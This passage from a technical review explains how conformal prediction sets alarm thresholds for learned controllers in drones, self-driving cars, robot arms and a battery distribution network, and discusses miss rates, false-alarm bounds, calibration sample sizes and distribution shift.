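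The algorithm ranks a new situation's surrogate score among those of the past unsafe situations, breaking ties at random, and warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them. For a setting ε and n unsafe situations, Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most

ε + 1/(n + 1).

The extra term appears because their rule rounds in the unsafe direction, and they compensate by first subtracting 1/(n + 1) from the target. With 30 unsafe situations and a 5% target, the system warns unless the new situation looks safer than all 30, the same threshold as in the example above.

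They present this as a provable 5% miss rate from 30 examples, though they acknowledge that 30 successes out of 30 would not prove with high confidence that a fixed warning system misses fewer than 5% of failures. Both statements are true, because the conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets. Their argument that standard statistical learning needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for their method, relies on Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact calculation from the previous section, the number of failures needed for 95% confidence also grows in proportion to 1/ε. For a 5% limit, it is about three times the marginal minimum, compared with thirty times under Hoeffding's inequality.

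They also show that when the calibration set of n failures is too small, any rule that uses only the order of the scores and keeps the miss rate below ε must flag at least a share 1 − (n + 1)ε of safe cases. With nine failures and a 5% target, that share is one half. A randomized alarm could flag every run on half the days, chosen at random, and use the lowest recorded score as its threshold on the others. It would flag fewer safe runs than an alarm that flags every run, but still too many to be of much use.

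The driving experiments used two public datasets of recorded traffic: nuScenes, with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset, with about 16,000. An existing model, Trajectron++, predicted where the other vehicles would go. The safety score was the distance to another vehicle, adjusted so that a car straight ahead counted as closer than one to the side. The average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the bound, even with only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%.

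The grasping experiment used simulated objects and a neural network that predicts the probability that a robot gripper will pick up an object. This probability was the surrogate score. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failed grasps and false alarms fell to 4%.

Luo and colleagues then deliberately degraded the surrogate by mixing in random noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose when noise made up a quarter of the score and rose further when it made up half. With pure noise, it was between 90% and 95%. A random score rarely raises the flag after calibration on successful runs, but after calibration on recorded failures it keeps the flag up nearly all the time, which an operator would notice within days.

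### Misses that come together

Luo and colleagues point out that the test cases need not be independent of one another. Each test case only has to be individually exchangeable with the calibration set. In their example, the calibration set contains short driving clips, each from a different scene, and the test set contains several clips from one new scene. The test clips resemble each other, but any one of them is still a random clip from a random scene, so the guaranteed miss probability applies to each.

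The network equivalent is a storm that causes failures on five days. If the calibration set has one randomly chosen failing day from each past storm, the chance of missing a randomly chosen failing day from the new storm is at most 5%. Suppose the chance is exactly 5% for each of the five days. The expected number of misses is then 0.25, whether or not the days are related. But the chance of missing all five failures is about one in three million if the misses are independent, and 5% if the five days always get the same score.

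Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They add that correlated misses are not much of a concern in practice because the miss rate varied little between the 100 splits of the Lyft data, but this evidence is weak. At a 6% setting they report a variance of 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so miss rates of 3% or 9% would not have been unusual. They had also sampled only one trajectory from each scene, which removed the correlation in question.

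### Learning from a person who stops bad runs

The drone alarm by Feldman and colleagues from the previous section needs no formula for safety. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops any that look unsafe, and the system records the drone's state at that moment as a failure. In later runs, the system measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded failure, subtracts the distance to the nearest recorded safe state, and raises a flag if the difference is small enough.

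To set the cut-off, the system calculates the same difference for each recorded failure, using its nearest neighbour among the other failures, and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest result. Using the same failures to build and calibrate the score would normally break exchangeability, but here it cannot make the cut-off too low. Adding the new failure to the records could only reduce the old failures' distances to their nearest neighbours, so leaving it out can only raise the cut-off or leave it unchanged. On average, the flag catches at least a share 1 − α of failures, and if no distances tie, the share caught exceeds 1 − α by less than 2/n.

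The guarantee covers whole runs, even though the flag checks every state and consecutive states are strongly related. A failing run stops at its first unsafe state, which comes from the same distribution as the recorded failures. If the flag stays down for the whole run, it is also down at that last state, which happens with probability at most α. A flag at the last state counts as a catch in the proof, even if a crash is unavoidable by then. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest that the person stop runs early, or that the engineer record a state from several steps before the failure.

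In the first simulation, the drone's controller had no information about four obstacles, and the drone crashed in 52% of runs. With an alarm calibrated on 25 recorded failures and a 20% target, the drone had no collisions in 50 test runs, although the alarm often interrupted the flight. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test runs each, unwarned failures stayed within the bound. The alarm performed about as well as a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that weighted safe and unsafe cases equally, and better than the other classifiers tested.

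In a second simulation, a neural network flew a drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45, which counted as failures. Each version of the alarm learned from 30 of these failures and 100 safe flights, and the average miss rate again stayed below the target. Simple compression of the images produced fewer false alarms than an autoencoder trained on the small data set or CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

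They also connected the alarm to a backup mode, which steers the drone towards a recorded safe flight. With a 10% target, this reduced collisions from 52% to 14% of 50 simulated runs. The target times the original failure rate is 5.2%, but that limits only failures without a warning, and a drone can still crash after the backup takes over. When the planner instead treated the flagged region as an obstacle, 32% of runs still ended in a collision. The crashes had moved to the corners of the obstacles, just outside the flagged region. The recorded failures came from the old controller, so the guarantee did not carry over to the changed one.

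Feldman and colleagues flew a real drone 30 times, on six routes, with a backup system based on the 52 unsafe flights among 100 simulated ones. The drone avoided some of the behaviour that the human labeller had objected to, such as flying through a ladder. The warning signal occasionally crossed its threshold, which it had not done in simulation, and they suggest that differences between the simulator and the real drone may explain this. Thirty flights are too few to verify a miss rate of about 10%, since only the flights that would have failed count towards it.

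### A distribution network that hands over to an optimiser

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* applies a similar rule to a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points (buses). Its score measures how much several neural networks disagree about the future costs of the learned agent's proposed action. A state is critical if the agent would go on to do much worse than a reference optimal controller, by violating more limits or operating at a higher cost. The critical states come from simulated days with load surges, solar dropouts, price spikes and similar disturbances. The threshold is set so that a chosen fraction ε of the critical states score below it.

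With ε at 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of the shortfall in reward. With ε at 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost. If the optimiser had taken over the same number of episodes chosen at random, it would have removed on average at most about 76% of the excess in the first case and 62% in the second. The score therefore picks out the worse episodes, but much of the benefit comes from running the optimiser most of the time.

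The disagreement score did better against standard novelty detectors. They distinguished unfamiliar days from familiar ones about as well, but their scores had almost no relation to how much reward the agent then lost, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for the disagreement score. An unfamiliar day is often harmless, so a flag calibrated on failures would raise many false alarms if its score measured only unfamiliarity.

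The threshold would need the finite-sample correction before ε could serve as a limit for future states. With 25 critical states and a 10% target, an ordinary quantile function may return the third-lowest score, and a new exchangeable state would fall below it with probability 3/26, or 11.5%. The corrected rule uses the second-lowest score, which lowers the probability to 7.7%. With thousands of cases, the correction makes little difference. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector calibrated on successful robot runs, also omits the correction and so describes its error level as approximate.

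Dependence between states is a bigger problem. An episode is one day of 24 hourly steps, and neighbouring hours have similar loads, sunshine and battery charge. A thousand critical states from 50 days are therefore much closer to 50 independent cases than to 1,000. A limit on the share of missed states also doesn't determine which states are missed. A 10% miss rate could mean that the flag misses every critical state on one bad day in ten, or that it comes an hour late on every day with ten critical hours.

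Both problems go away if the engineer treats each whole episode as one case. Each failing episode's score is the highest it reaches up to the last moment when the optimiser could still prevent the failure, and n is the number of independent failing episodes. The guarantee then covers only the first takeover in a new episode. If the learned agent later gets control back, the optimiser may have left the batteries at a charge the agent alone would never have reached, and the calibration set contains no such cases. Future failures must also resemble the simulated ones, which is the hardest condition to check.

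### Where the failures come from

A simulator can supply hundreds of failures where the real network might have one every three years. The simplest way to keep the different kinds of failure in proportion is to sample days as often as they occur in reality and run the controller until it has failed enough times. At one failure in 1,000 days, 30 failures take about 30,000 simulated days. Feldman, Harp and colleagues did this for their test aircraft, drawing its uncertain flight characteristics at random until they had 50 failing flights. Their guarantee assumes the real aircraft is one more random draw, so it holds only on average over possible aircraft. The alarm may work badly on every flight of a particular aircraft.

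An engineer can collect failures faster by simulating only days with heavy loads. Luo and colleagues found that deleting safe examples from the calibration data made no real difference to their results, because the algorithm uses only the unsafe ones. But simulating only heavy loads changes which failures occur. If overvoltages on sunny spring days make up a third of real failures and are absent from the calibration set, the flag could miss most of those overvoltages.

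Even with the right mix of days, a simulator leaves out the failures that come from its own errors. This is a particular concern on the battery network, because the learned controller was trained in a simulator. Training there removes many of the failures that the simulator can produce, and the real ones that remain may come from a wrong cable impedance or a battery that responds slowly. Suppose that a tenth of real failures are of a kind that the simulator never produces, and that the flag misses all of them. A 5% miss rate on the rest then becomes

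0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

Fault injection fills some of these gaps. The engineer freezes a voltage sensor, disconnects a capacitor bank or falsifies a measurement, in the simulator or on test equipment, and records the days that fail. The calibration set then contains the chosen faults in the chosen proportions, which may not match how often each fault occurs in service. To correct for this, the engineer can calculate a threshold for each type of fault and use the lowest. The miss rate is then at most α for every type, whatever the mix, although a 5% limit requires at least 19 failures of each type. Feldman and colleagues similarly propose that when two people disagree about what is unsafe, the flag should be raised whenever either person's alarm would go off. Neither approach covers types of fault that were not injected.

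Near misses have the advantage of coming from the real network. The engineer could count every day on which the voltage came within 1% of the limit, which is like raising the limit on the true safety score in Luo and colleagues' method. The guarantee then applies to near misses and failures together. If one in ten of these cases is a real failure, a 5% miss rate overall would allow the flag to miss half of the real failures. It would probably miss fewer if the score rises with severity, since real failures would then score higher than near misses. But a sudden equipment fault can cause a failure without a near miss first, and a calibration set made up mostly of slow voltage drifts would give little evidence of how well the flag catches such failures.

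A few real failures can still help check a threshold calibrated on substitutes. If the true miss rate were 5%, the flag would miss at least two of the first three independent failures only about 0.7% of the time, so two such misses would be strong evidence that the substitutes were unrepresentative. Catching all three would be only weak evidence that the miss rate is as low as 5%, because a flag with a 20% miss rate would do so about half the time.

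## Calibrating on successful runs to bound false alarms

Three months of ordinary operation would give the battery network's engineer about 90 successful days and probably no failures. Robots fail more often, but robotics researchers also mostly calibrate on successes. Many robot controllers learn by imitating recordings of people doing the task correctly, so their training data contain no failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, add that one controller can fail a simple task in many ways. Their controller was supposed to put a square nut on a peg, but it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted at various angles or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the rest. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that making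 a robot fail on purpose can also endanger the robot and its surroundings.

Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the probability that it is ever flagged is at most α.

### Why the bound has to cover the whole run

Checking the score many times during a run gives the flag many chances to go up by mistake. If each check has a 5% false-alarm probability and the checks are independent, the flag goes up in 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of good runs with 100 checks. With the battery network's 96 checks a day, it would go up on 99.3% of good days.

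Real checks are not independent, since a score that is high at noon is probably still high at 12:15. If all the checks in a run always gave the same result, the false-alarm rate for the whole run would stay at 5%. The actual rate falls between 5% and the rate for independent checks, and the engineer cannot calculate it without a model of how the scores change over time.

Dividing α among the checks works even when the checks are dependent, because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the checks' separate probabilities. With α at 5% and 100 checks, each check gets a limit of 0.05%. Guaranteeing that limit takes at least 1,999 successful runs, or more than five years at one run a day, whereas a 5% limit takes only 19. The two usual remedies avoid needing so many runs by reducing each run to a single number before ranking.

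### One threshold from each run's highest score

The battery network already uses the simpler remedy. Each day's score is its largest spread in any quarter-hour, so a threshold calibrated on successful days limits false alarms over the whole day, regardless of how many checks there are or how strongly they depend on one another.

The drawback is that the most variable part of a normal run sets the threshold for the whole run. Suppose that on good days the spread is about 0.05 at night and 0.3 at the evening peak, but on a few of those days the evening spread comes close to 0.5. The threshold will then be about 0.5. A battery fault at 3 a.m. that raises the spread to 0.25, five times its normal value, will not raise the flag, which may not go up until the evening, when the batteries are already empty.

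### A threshold that follows the run

A threshold that varies with time can be low at night and high in the evening. The version that keeps the whole-run guarantee is a functional band, which treats the entire curve of scores in a run as one case. Xu and colleagues use this method, and so do Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. It has five steps:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups, A and B.
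2. From group A, calculate the average score μ(t) at each moment t and a width s(t), which measures how far scores normally stray from the average at that moment.
3. For each run in group B, with scores S(t), find the largest standardised excess, D = maxₜ [S(t) − μ(t)] / s(t).
4. Let h be the k-th smallest of these D values, with k = ⌈(b + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where b is the number of runs in group B.
5. In a new run, raise the flag at any moment when S(t) exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

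A new run crosses the band exactly when its D exceeds h, so the band is the maximum-score method applied to a standardised score. Because the average and width come only from group A, the formula for D applies in the same way to the group B runs and the new run. If group A is too small to give good estimates, the false-alarm bound still holds, but the flag becomes less sensitive.

Suppose that on the battery network the average is 0.05 at night and 0.3 in the evening, the widths are 0.02 and 0.08, and h is 2.5. The threshold is then 0.10 at night and 0.50 in the evening, and the fault at 3 a.m. raises the flag at once. A fault that starts during the evening peak still has to push the score past 0.50, so the band doesn't flag it any sooner.

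The band needs a larger number of successful runs, because only those in group B count towards the minimum of 19 for a 5% limit. It also needs each time step to fall at a similar stage in every run. Every day on the network has 96 quarter-hours, but a robot may take twice as long as usual over a task. The band then compares its grasp with a moment when most other runs were nearly finished. Robot runs also end at different times, so Park and colleagues extend the shorter ones by repeating their final score.

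A simpler time-varying threshold uses the scores at each moment separately, for example by taking their 95% quantile. This brings back the problem of repeated checks, and Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover it. They still use it for the main results of their system, FIPER, because it gave the best combination of accuracy and speed. They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). The average results, for target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, were:

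| Threshold | Whole-run bound in familiar conditions | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from run maxima | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Functional band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Each moment separately | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The threshold without a guarantee caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but it flagged more than a third of the successful runs. The band caught many more failures than the constant threshold, with a few more false alarms. Its alarms were no earlier on average, but each average covers only the failures that threshold caught, and the band may have caught its extra failures late. The false alarm rates of 13% and 16% do not contradict the guarantee, because most of the test runs took place in changed conditions.

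### What the scores measure

Many robot controllers plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each new plan partly overlaps the previous one. A score called STAC, which dates from 2024 and is presented again in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), measures how much the two disagree. These controllers draw each plan at random from a distribution, so two plans can differ by chance. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans each time, measures the statistical distance between successive batches where they overlap, and adds up the distances over the run. The total never falls, so its final value is its maximum, and one threshold set from the final totals of successful runs bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

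Adding up the distances also delays the alarm, because a failing run has to accumulate more disagreement than nearly any complete successful run. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a functional band, the average detection time on the square-nut task fell from 352 steps to 119. An average successful run took 151 steps, so the original alarm typically came long after the robot should have finished. The band was faster in all eight comparisons, but a combined measure of accuracy got worse in three. Römer and colleagues found that running totals identify failures mainly because failing runs last longer. A simple timer would catch some of the same failures, but run length would not help on the battery network, where every run lasts a day.

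Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect system worked best with a novelty score called logpZO. A neural network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard normal noise. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from the centre of that distribution, and it tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. On the square-nut task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans. STAC was too slow for their real robots, though the delay would not matter to a controller that acts every fifteen minutes.

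FIPER uses a novelty score and an indecision score together. The novelty score compares two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The gap between their outputs tends to grow when an observation is unlike those in training. The indecision score samples a batch of plans, divides the space of possible positions into cells, and calculates the entropy of the plans' distribution over the cells. If the controller has two clear options, with half the plans clustered tightly to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the variance is high but the entropy is low because the plans occupy few cells. Plans scattered over many cells have high entropy.

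FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises the flag only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. This preserves the bound on false alarms, because any run that raises the flag must also have crossed the novelty threshold. If either score could raise the flag, the two false-alarm rates could add up, and each score would need a limit of α/2 to keep the total within α. With constant thresholds and unchanged limits, switching from "both" to "either" raised the share of failures caught from 59% to 93% and the share of good runs flagged from 13% to 57%.

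*Learned failure scores.* Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, so one model can attempt many tasks. Park and colleagues train a small network to compute a failure score from such a model's internal activations. Their training data include failures, but each run has only one label, success or failure. A run that fails when the robot misplaces a carrot may still contain a good grasp, so labelling every step as a failure would teach the network to flag good steps. Instead, the training objective pushes the highest score in each failing run above the highest score in each successful one. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failing run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The threshold is a functional band calibrated on separate successful runs.

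### How many runs support the promised rate

These studies often used too few calibration runs for their target false-alarm rates. The last column below is 1/(n + 1), the lowest false-alarm limit that n runs can guarantee with a finite threshold.

| System and setting | Successful runs that set the threshold | Target false-alarm rate | Lowest rate they can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, simulated | 50 | 5% | 2.0% |
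| STAC, real robot | 10 | 5% | 9.1% |
| FAIL-Detect, simulated | 70 to 693 | 5% | 1.4% to 0.14% |
| FAIL-Detect, real robots | 12 to 23 | 5% | 7.7% to 4.2% |
| FIPER, simulated | 50 | 1% to 10% | 2.0% |
| FIPER, real robots | 10 | 1% to 10% | 9.1% |

For FAIL-Detect, the table counts only the runs in group B. For FIPER, it assumes the constant threshold, since the band would leave even fewer runs. With ten runs, the only threshold that guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate is infinite. A finite threshold from so few runs may work well, but the theorem does not support its stated rate. On their real robots, Xu and colleagues found that changing α between 1% and 10% made little difference, because the small calibration sets gave the same threshold for several values of α.

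Another problem with FIPER is that it uses the same runs to train the novelty score and set the threshold, although its bound requires separate sets. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but reused the runs because doing so worked well in their experiments. Scores tend to be lower on training runs, so the threshold may be too low and cause too many false alarms. The researchers also chose the window lengths and the type of threshold based on results across the test tasks, so the reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic.

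Agia gives the clearest comparison of target and measured false-alarm rates, from a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. In familiar conditions, with 50 calibration runs and a 5% target, the main version of STAC flagged 6% of successful runs. Two versions that used other statistical distances flagged 5% and 10%. The 6% result is unsurprising, because a correctly calculated threshold from 50 independent runs has about a 19% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 6%. The main version also caught every failure in those conditions, after 7.2 seconds on average.

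### When conditions change

The guarantee no longer applies once new runs differ from the calibration runs, and how much the false-alarm rate then changes depends on the score. In the box-closing task, Agia changed the size of the box, and the controller's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. STAC's false-alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%, and it still caught 99% of the failures, though the average time to an alarm doubled to 14.7 seconds. Another score measured how closely the robot's observations resembled those in the calibration runs. Its false-alarm rate rose from 2% in familiar conditions to 100% with the new boxes.

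Both scores used the same calibration runs and the same 5% target, so an engineer could not have predicted from the calibration which one would still work after the change. The second score responded to the unfamiliar box whether or not the robot could handle it. On the battery network, a similar score might rise every day after a new housing estate connected to the grid, and the optimiser would run the network even if the learned controller still worked well. A long series of flags on good days would at least suggest that the calibration was out of date.

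In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved a camera up by 10 cm in the middle of each run, and bands calibrated before the change still worked well. On real robots, they crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and put a spatula next to it, and in another task they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Most of the scores they tested then performed worse with bands from the original conditions, and in some cases the flag went up in nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but an operator has to collect those successes first.

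They suggest that some of these false alarms were justified, because successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot folding towels. But an engineer who cares about slow or jerky runs should include them in the definition of failure before calibrating, since otherwise almost any false alarm could be excused afterwards.

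Park and colleagues calibrate on some tasks and test on unseen ones. They say that exchangeability still holds "approximately", and support this by showing that the scores of successful runs follow similar curves on both sets of tasks. This evidence covers only the tasks they tried, so it does not bound the false-alarm rate on an operator's next task.

### How many failures the flags catch

Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare because tasks, controllers and false-alarm rates differ. Römer and colleagues ran STAC and logpZO on the same tasks with the same type of constant threshold, and replaced STAC's running total with a sum over a recent window.

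| Simulated task | STAC: failures caught | STAC: good runs flagged | logpZO: failures caught | logpZO: good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 9% | 14% | 57% | 23% |
| Stacking blocks | 35% | 4% | 48% | 10% |
| Pushing a T-shape | 49% | 7% | 17% | 7% |

Neither score is better on every task. In block sorting, STAC flagged good runs more often than failing ones, so it was worse than chance. Römer and colleagues explain that sorting offers several correct ways to proceed. When the controller commits to one, its new plans differ sharply from the old ones, and the score rises although nothing is wrong. On the T-shape task, the two flags had the same false-alarm rate, but STAC caught almost three times as many failures.

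The results below, from the 2026 comparison by Park and colleagues, are for two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π₀, on simulated household tasks. The metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs left unflagged, so a flag that doesn't depend on the run gets 50%. SAFE is an earlier learned score that treats every step of a failing run as a failure. The last row is FIPER's entropy score on its own.

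| Score | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, familiar tasks | π₀, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| SAFE (its better version) | 82.3% | 77.5% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| logpZO | 65.8% | 54.5% | 78.6% | 68.1% |
| STAC | 66.5% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 49.0% |
| FIPER's entropy score | 60.7% | 60.4% | 67.2% | 60.9% |

The first two scores learned from labelled failures, and Park and colleagues also gave logpZO information about failures to make the comparison fairer. STAC and the entropy score had no such information, and they used ten sampled plans per step, whereas Xu and colleagues used 256 for STAC. The gap therefore shows mainly that examples of failure help when they are available. It is weaker evidence that a learned score would still do best with no failures to train on.

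On a real robot arm running a third model, π₀.₅, the new score reached 91% to 97% balanced accuracy in two groups of tasks, including tasks outside its training set. SAFE scored slightly higher, 99%, on one familiar group but fell to 80% on new tasks of the same kind.

These results average over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, much higher than in the other studies. If the false-alarm rate for OpenVLA on new tasks was actually 20%, its balanced accuracy of 83.4% means the flag caught about 87% of failures. On the battery network, that rate would produce about 73 false alarms a year, and failures are so rare there that almost every alarm would be false.

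Park and colleagues also report a version of the accuracy measure that gives less credit for late alarms. Comparing the two measures implies that, for OpenVLA on new tasks, the average alarm came between 34% and 51% of the way through the failing runs that the flag caught. Failures began 40% of the way through on average, according to labels that another AI model produced from the videos. Many of the alarms therefore probably came close to the start of the failure, but even a prompt alarm helps little if the robot has already dropped a plate.

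Some failures are hard to catch because the controller behaves consistently while doing the wrong thing. In Agia's tests, STAC caught only 44% of such failures, in which a robot stalled or confidently put an object in the wrong place. Adding a general vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot was making progress raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC alone caught eight of ten failures and flagged one of ten successes, while the combination caught all ten failures with the same single false alarm.

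The combined system has no bound on its false-alarm rate, because only STAC's threshold comes from conformal calibration. An engineer could restore the bound by also calibrating the second monitor on successful runs and splitting α between the two monitors. An engineer with enough labelled failures to train a score like Park and colleagues' could also hold some out of training and use them to bound the miss rate.

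## Forecasting the system's path and flagging when the safety margin is too small

The spread among the battery network's five neural networks has no physical units, so an operator can't use it to judge how close the voltage will come to its limit. A flag based on forecast errors avoids this problem. As in the earlier overvoltage example, calibration on ordinary days gives a bound on the forecast error, and the flag goes up when any state within that bound of the forecast is unsafe.

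Engineers often express voltage in "per unit", as a multiple of its nominal value. Suppose the upper limit is 1.05 per unit and the forecast for one quarter-hour is 1.035, which leaves a margin of 0.015. An error bound of 0.012 puts the top of the prediction region at 1.047, which doesn't trigger a flag, but a bound of 0.018 puts it at 1.053, which does, even though the forecast is the same. A less accurate model therefore causes more flags, because its error bound is larger.

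To find the bound, the engineer subtracts the forecast from the actual voltage on each calibration day and takes the k-th smallest difference, with k as before. The difference keeps its sign because only a forecast that is too low can miss an overvoltage. If the network also has a lower voltage limit, the engineer can use the absolute error instead to cover both limits.

### Forecasts over several steps

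The optimiser needs time to bring the voltage down, so the forecast has to cover more than one step. Suppose it covers the next ten 15-minute steps, and the operator wants a 95% chance that the whole path stays inside the region. Splitting the 5% error evenly, as with repeated checks of a score, leaves 0.5% for each step, which requires at least 199 calibration runs.

Reducing each run to one number, as the functional band does for scores, takes only 19. If eₜ is the size of the forecast error at step t and wₜ is a width that reflects how large errors usually are at that step, the number for the run is

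D = maxₜ eₜ / wₜ.

With h as the k-th smallest D among the calibration runs, the region at step t extends h·wₜ either side of the forecast.

The widths matter because errors usually grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose the widths are 0.004 for the first step and 0.020 for the tenth, and h is 0.9. The margins are then 0.0036 and 0.018, so a forecast of 1.035 raises the flag at the tenth step but not at the first. If the widths were equal, the largest error would usually be at the tenth step, and a margin of about 0.018 would apply at every step. A forecast of 1.035 for the first step, a quarter-hour ahead, would then raise the flag, even though the model is rarely wrong by more than 0.004 at that step.

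Any positive widths keep the guarantee if the engineer fixes them without using the calibration runs. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues suggest setting each width to the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, which may be the forecasting model's own training data. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues instead weight the error at each step by the inverse of that step's width. Using separate runs, they choose the weights that minimise the 95% quantile of each run's largest weighted error. The weights must add up to one, since otherwise the optimiser could reduce the quantile to zero by setting every weight to zero.

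Cleaveland and colleagues compared this method with splitting the error, using a 95% coverage target. In the first test, a neural network predicted the positions of simulated pedestrians at 20 moments over the next 2.5 seconds. The researchers used 50 of the 646 calibration runs to choose the weights. Over 100 trials, the regions covered 99.45% of paths on average with split errors and 95.58% with optimised weights. In the second test, which predicted an F-16's altitude over 25 steps, the figures were 99.3% and 95.3%. Splitting the error gives higher coverage because it produces larger regions, which would raise more flags. The difference in size was greater for the pedestrians, whose forecast errors included more extreme values.

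Using more runs to choose the weights made the regions for the F-16 slightly smaller, but it also made their coverage more variable because fewer runs remained for calibration. For pedestrians, the survey's simpler rule gave somewhat larger regions than the optimised weights. Its coverage was also close to 95%, and it took a fraction of a millisecond to compute.

So far the guarantee covers one forecast, made at a fixed time of day. A flag that checks a new ten-step forecast every quarter-hour uses 96 forecasts a day, which contain 960 predictions that could be wrong. Splitting a 5% error allowance equally among those predictions would require at least 19,199 days of data. Using the largest normalised error over all of each day's forecasts still requires only 19 days, plus the days used to choose the widths. Some methods, including one for a robot among moving obstacles, update the regions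 during operation, but Cleaveland and colleagues note that such methods tend to guarantee only average coverage over long periods.

### Requirements that a single limit cannot express

A network operator might tolerate a voltage above 1.05 if it comes back down within 15 minutes. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements like this, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It gives each path a robustness value whose size is the margin and whose sign is positive if the path meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.

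For the requirement that voltage never exceeds 1.05, the margin at each moment is 1.05 minus the voltage, and the robustness is the smallest margin along the path. If the voltages at quarter-hour intervals are 1.03, 1.06 and 1.04, the robustness is −0.01. Under the more tolerant requirement, each moment is assigned the larger of its own margin and the margin a quarter-hour later, and the robustness is the smallest of these values. The same voltages then have a robustness of 0.01 and meet the requirement.

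Runtime verification means checking such a requirement while the system operates, before the whole path is known. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, describe two ways to do this with a forecast. The direct method calculates the robustness of the forecast path and calibrates a bound, C, on how far it exceeds the robustness of the actual path. It raises a flag unless the predicted robustness is greater than C. The indirect method calibrates the forecast of the state at each step, which gives a region around the forecast path. It then finds the lowest robustness that any path inside the region could have and raises a flag if that value is zero or less.

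The direct method needs less data and gives less cautious estimates, because it counts only errors that affect the requirement. The indirect method shows the operator which part of the requirement is at risk and when, which helps them choose a response. For the indirect method, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues split the allowed error probability across the time steps, so a 5% limit over 200 steps requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Calibrating on each run's largest normalised error instead would cut that to 19, plus some runs to set the widths. With either method, the forecasting model needs no retraining when the requirement changes.

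Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, or 200 steps. With 5,680 calibration flights and a 5% limit on how often the error bound could fail, the direct method's bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. Neither method cleared a flight that then broke the altitude requirement. That result alone is weak evidence, since a monitor that flagged every flight would achieve it too.

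The second test used two learned controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane around a long bend. One requirement limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the other gave the car five seconds to recover from a smaller deviation. Each controller had 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method. Across the four combinations of controller and requirement, the direct method's error bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, and at most two runs broke the requirement without a flag. With so few calibration and test runs, a result of 92 could occur by chance at a 5% limit. These results depend on the test runs resembling the calibration runs, an assumption that *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxes.

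### Systems with several possible futures

Suppose clouds might reach the network's solar panels in the next hour. The voltage will peak at 1.02 if they do and 1.055 if they don't. A forecast of the average, 1.0375, is wrong either way, and a region wide enough to cover both outcomes doesn't show which one is dangerous.

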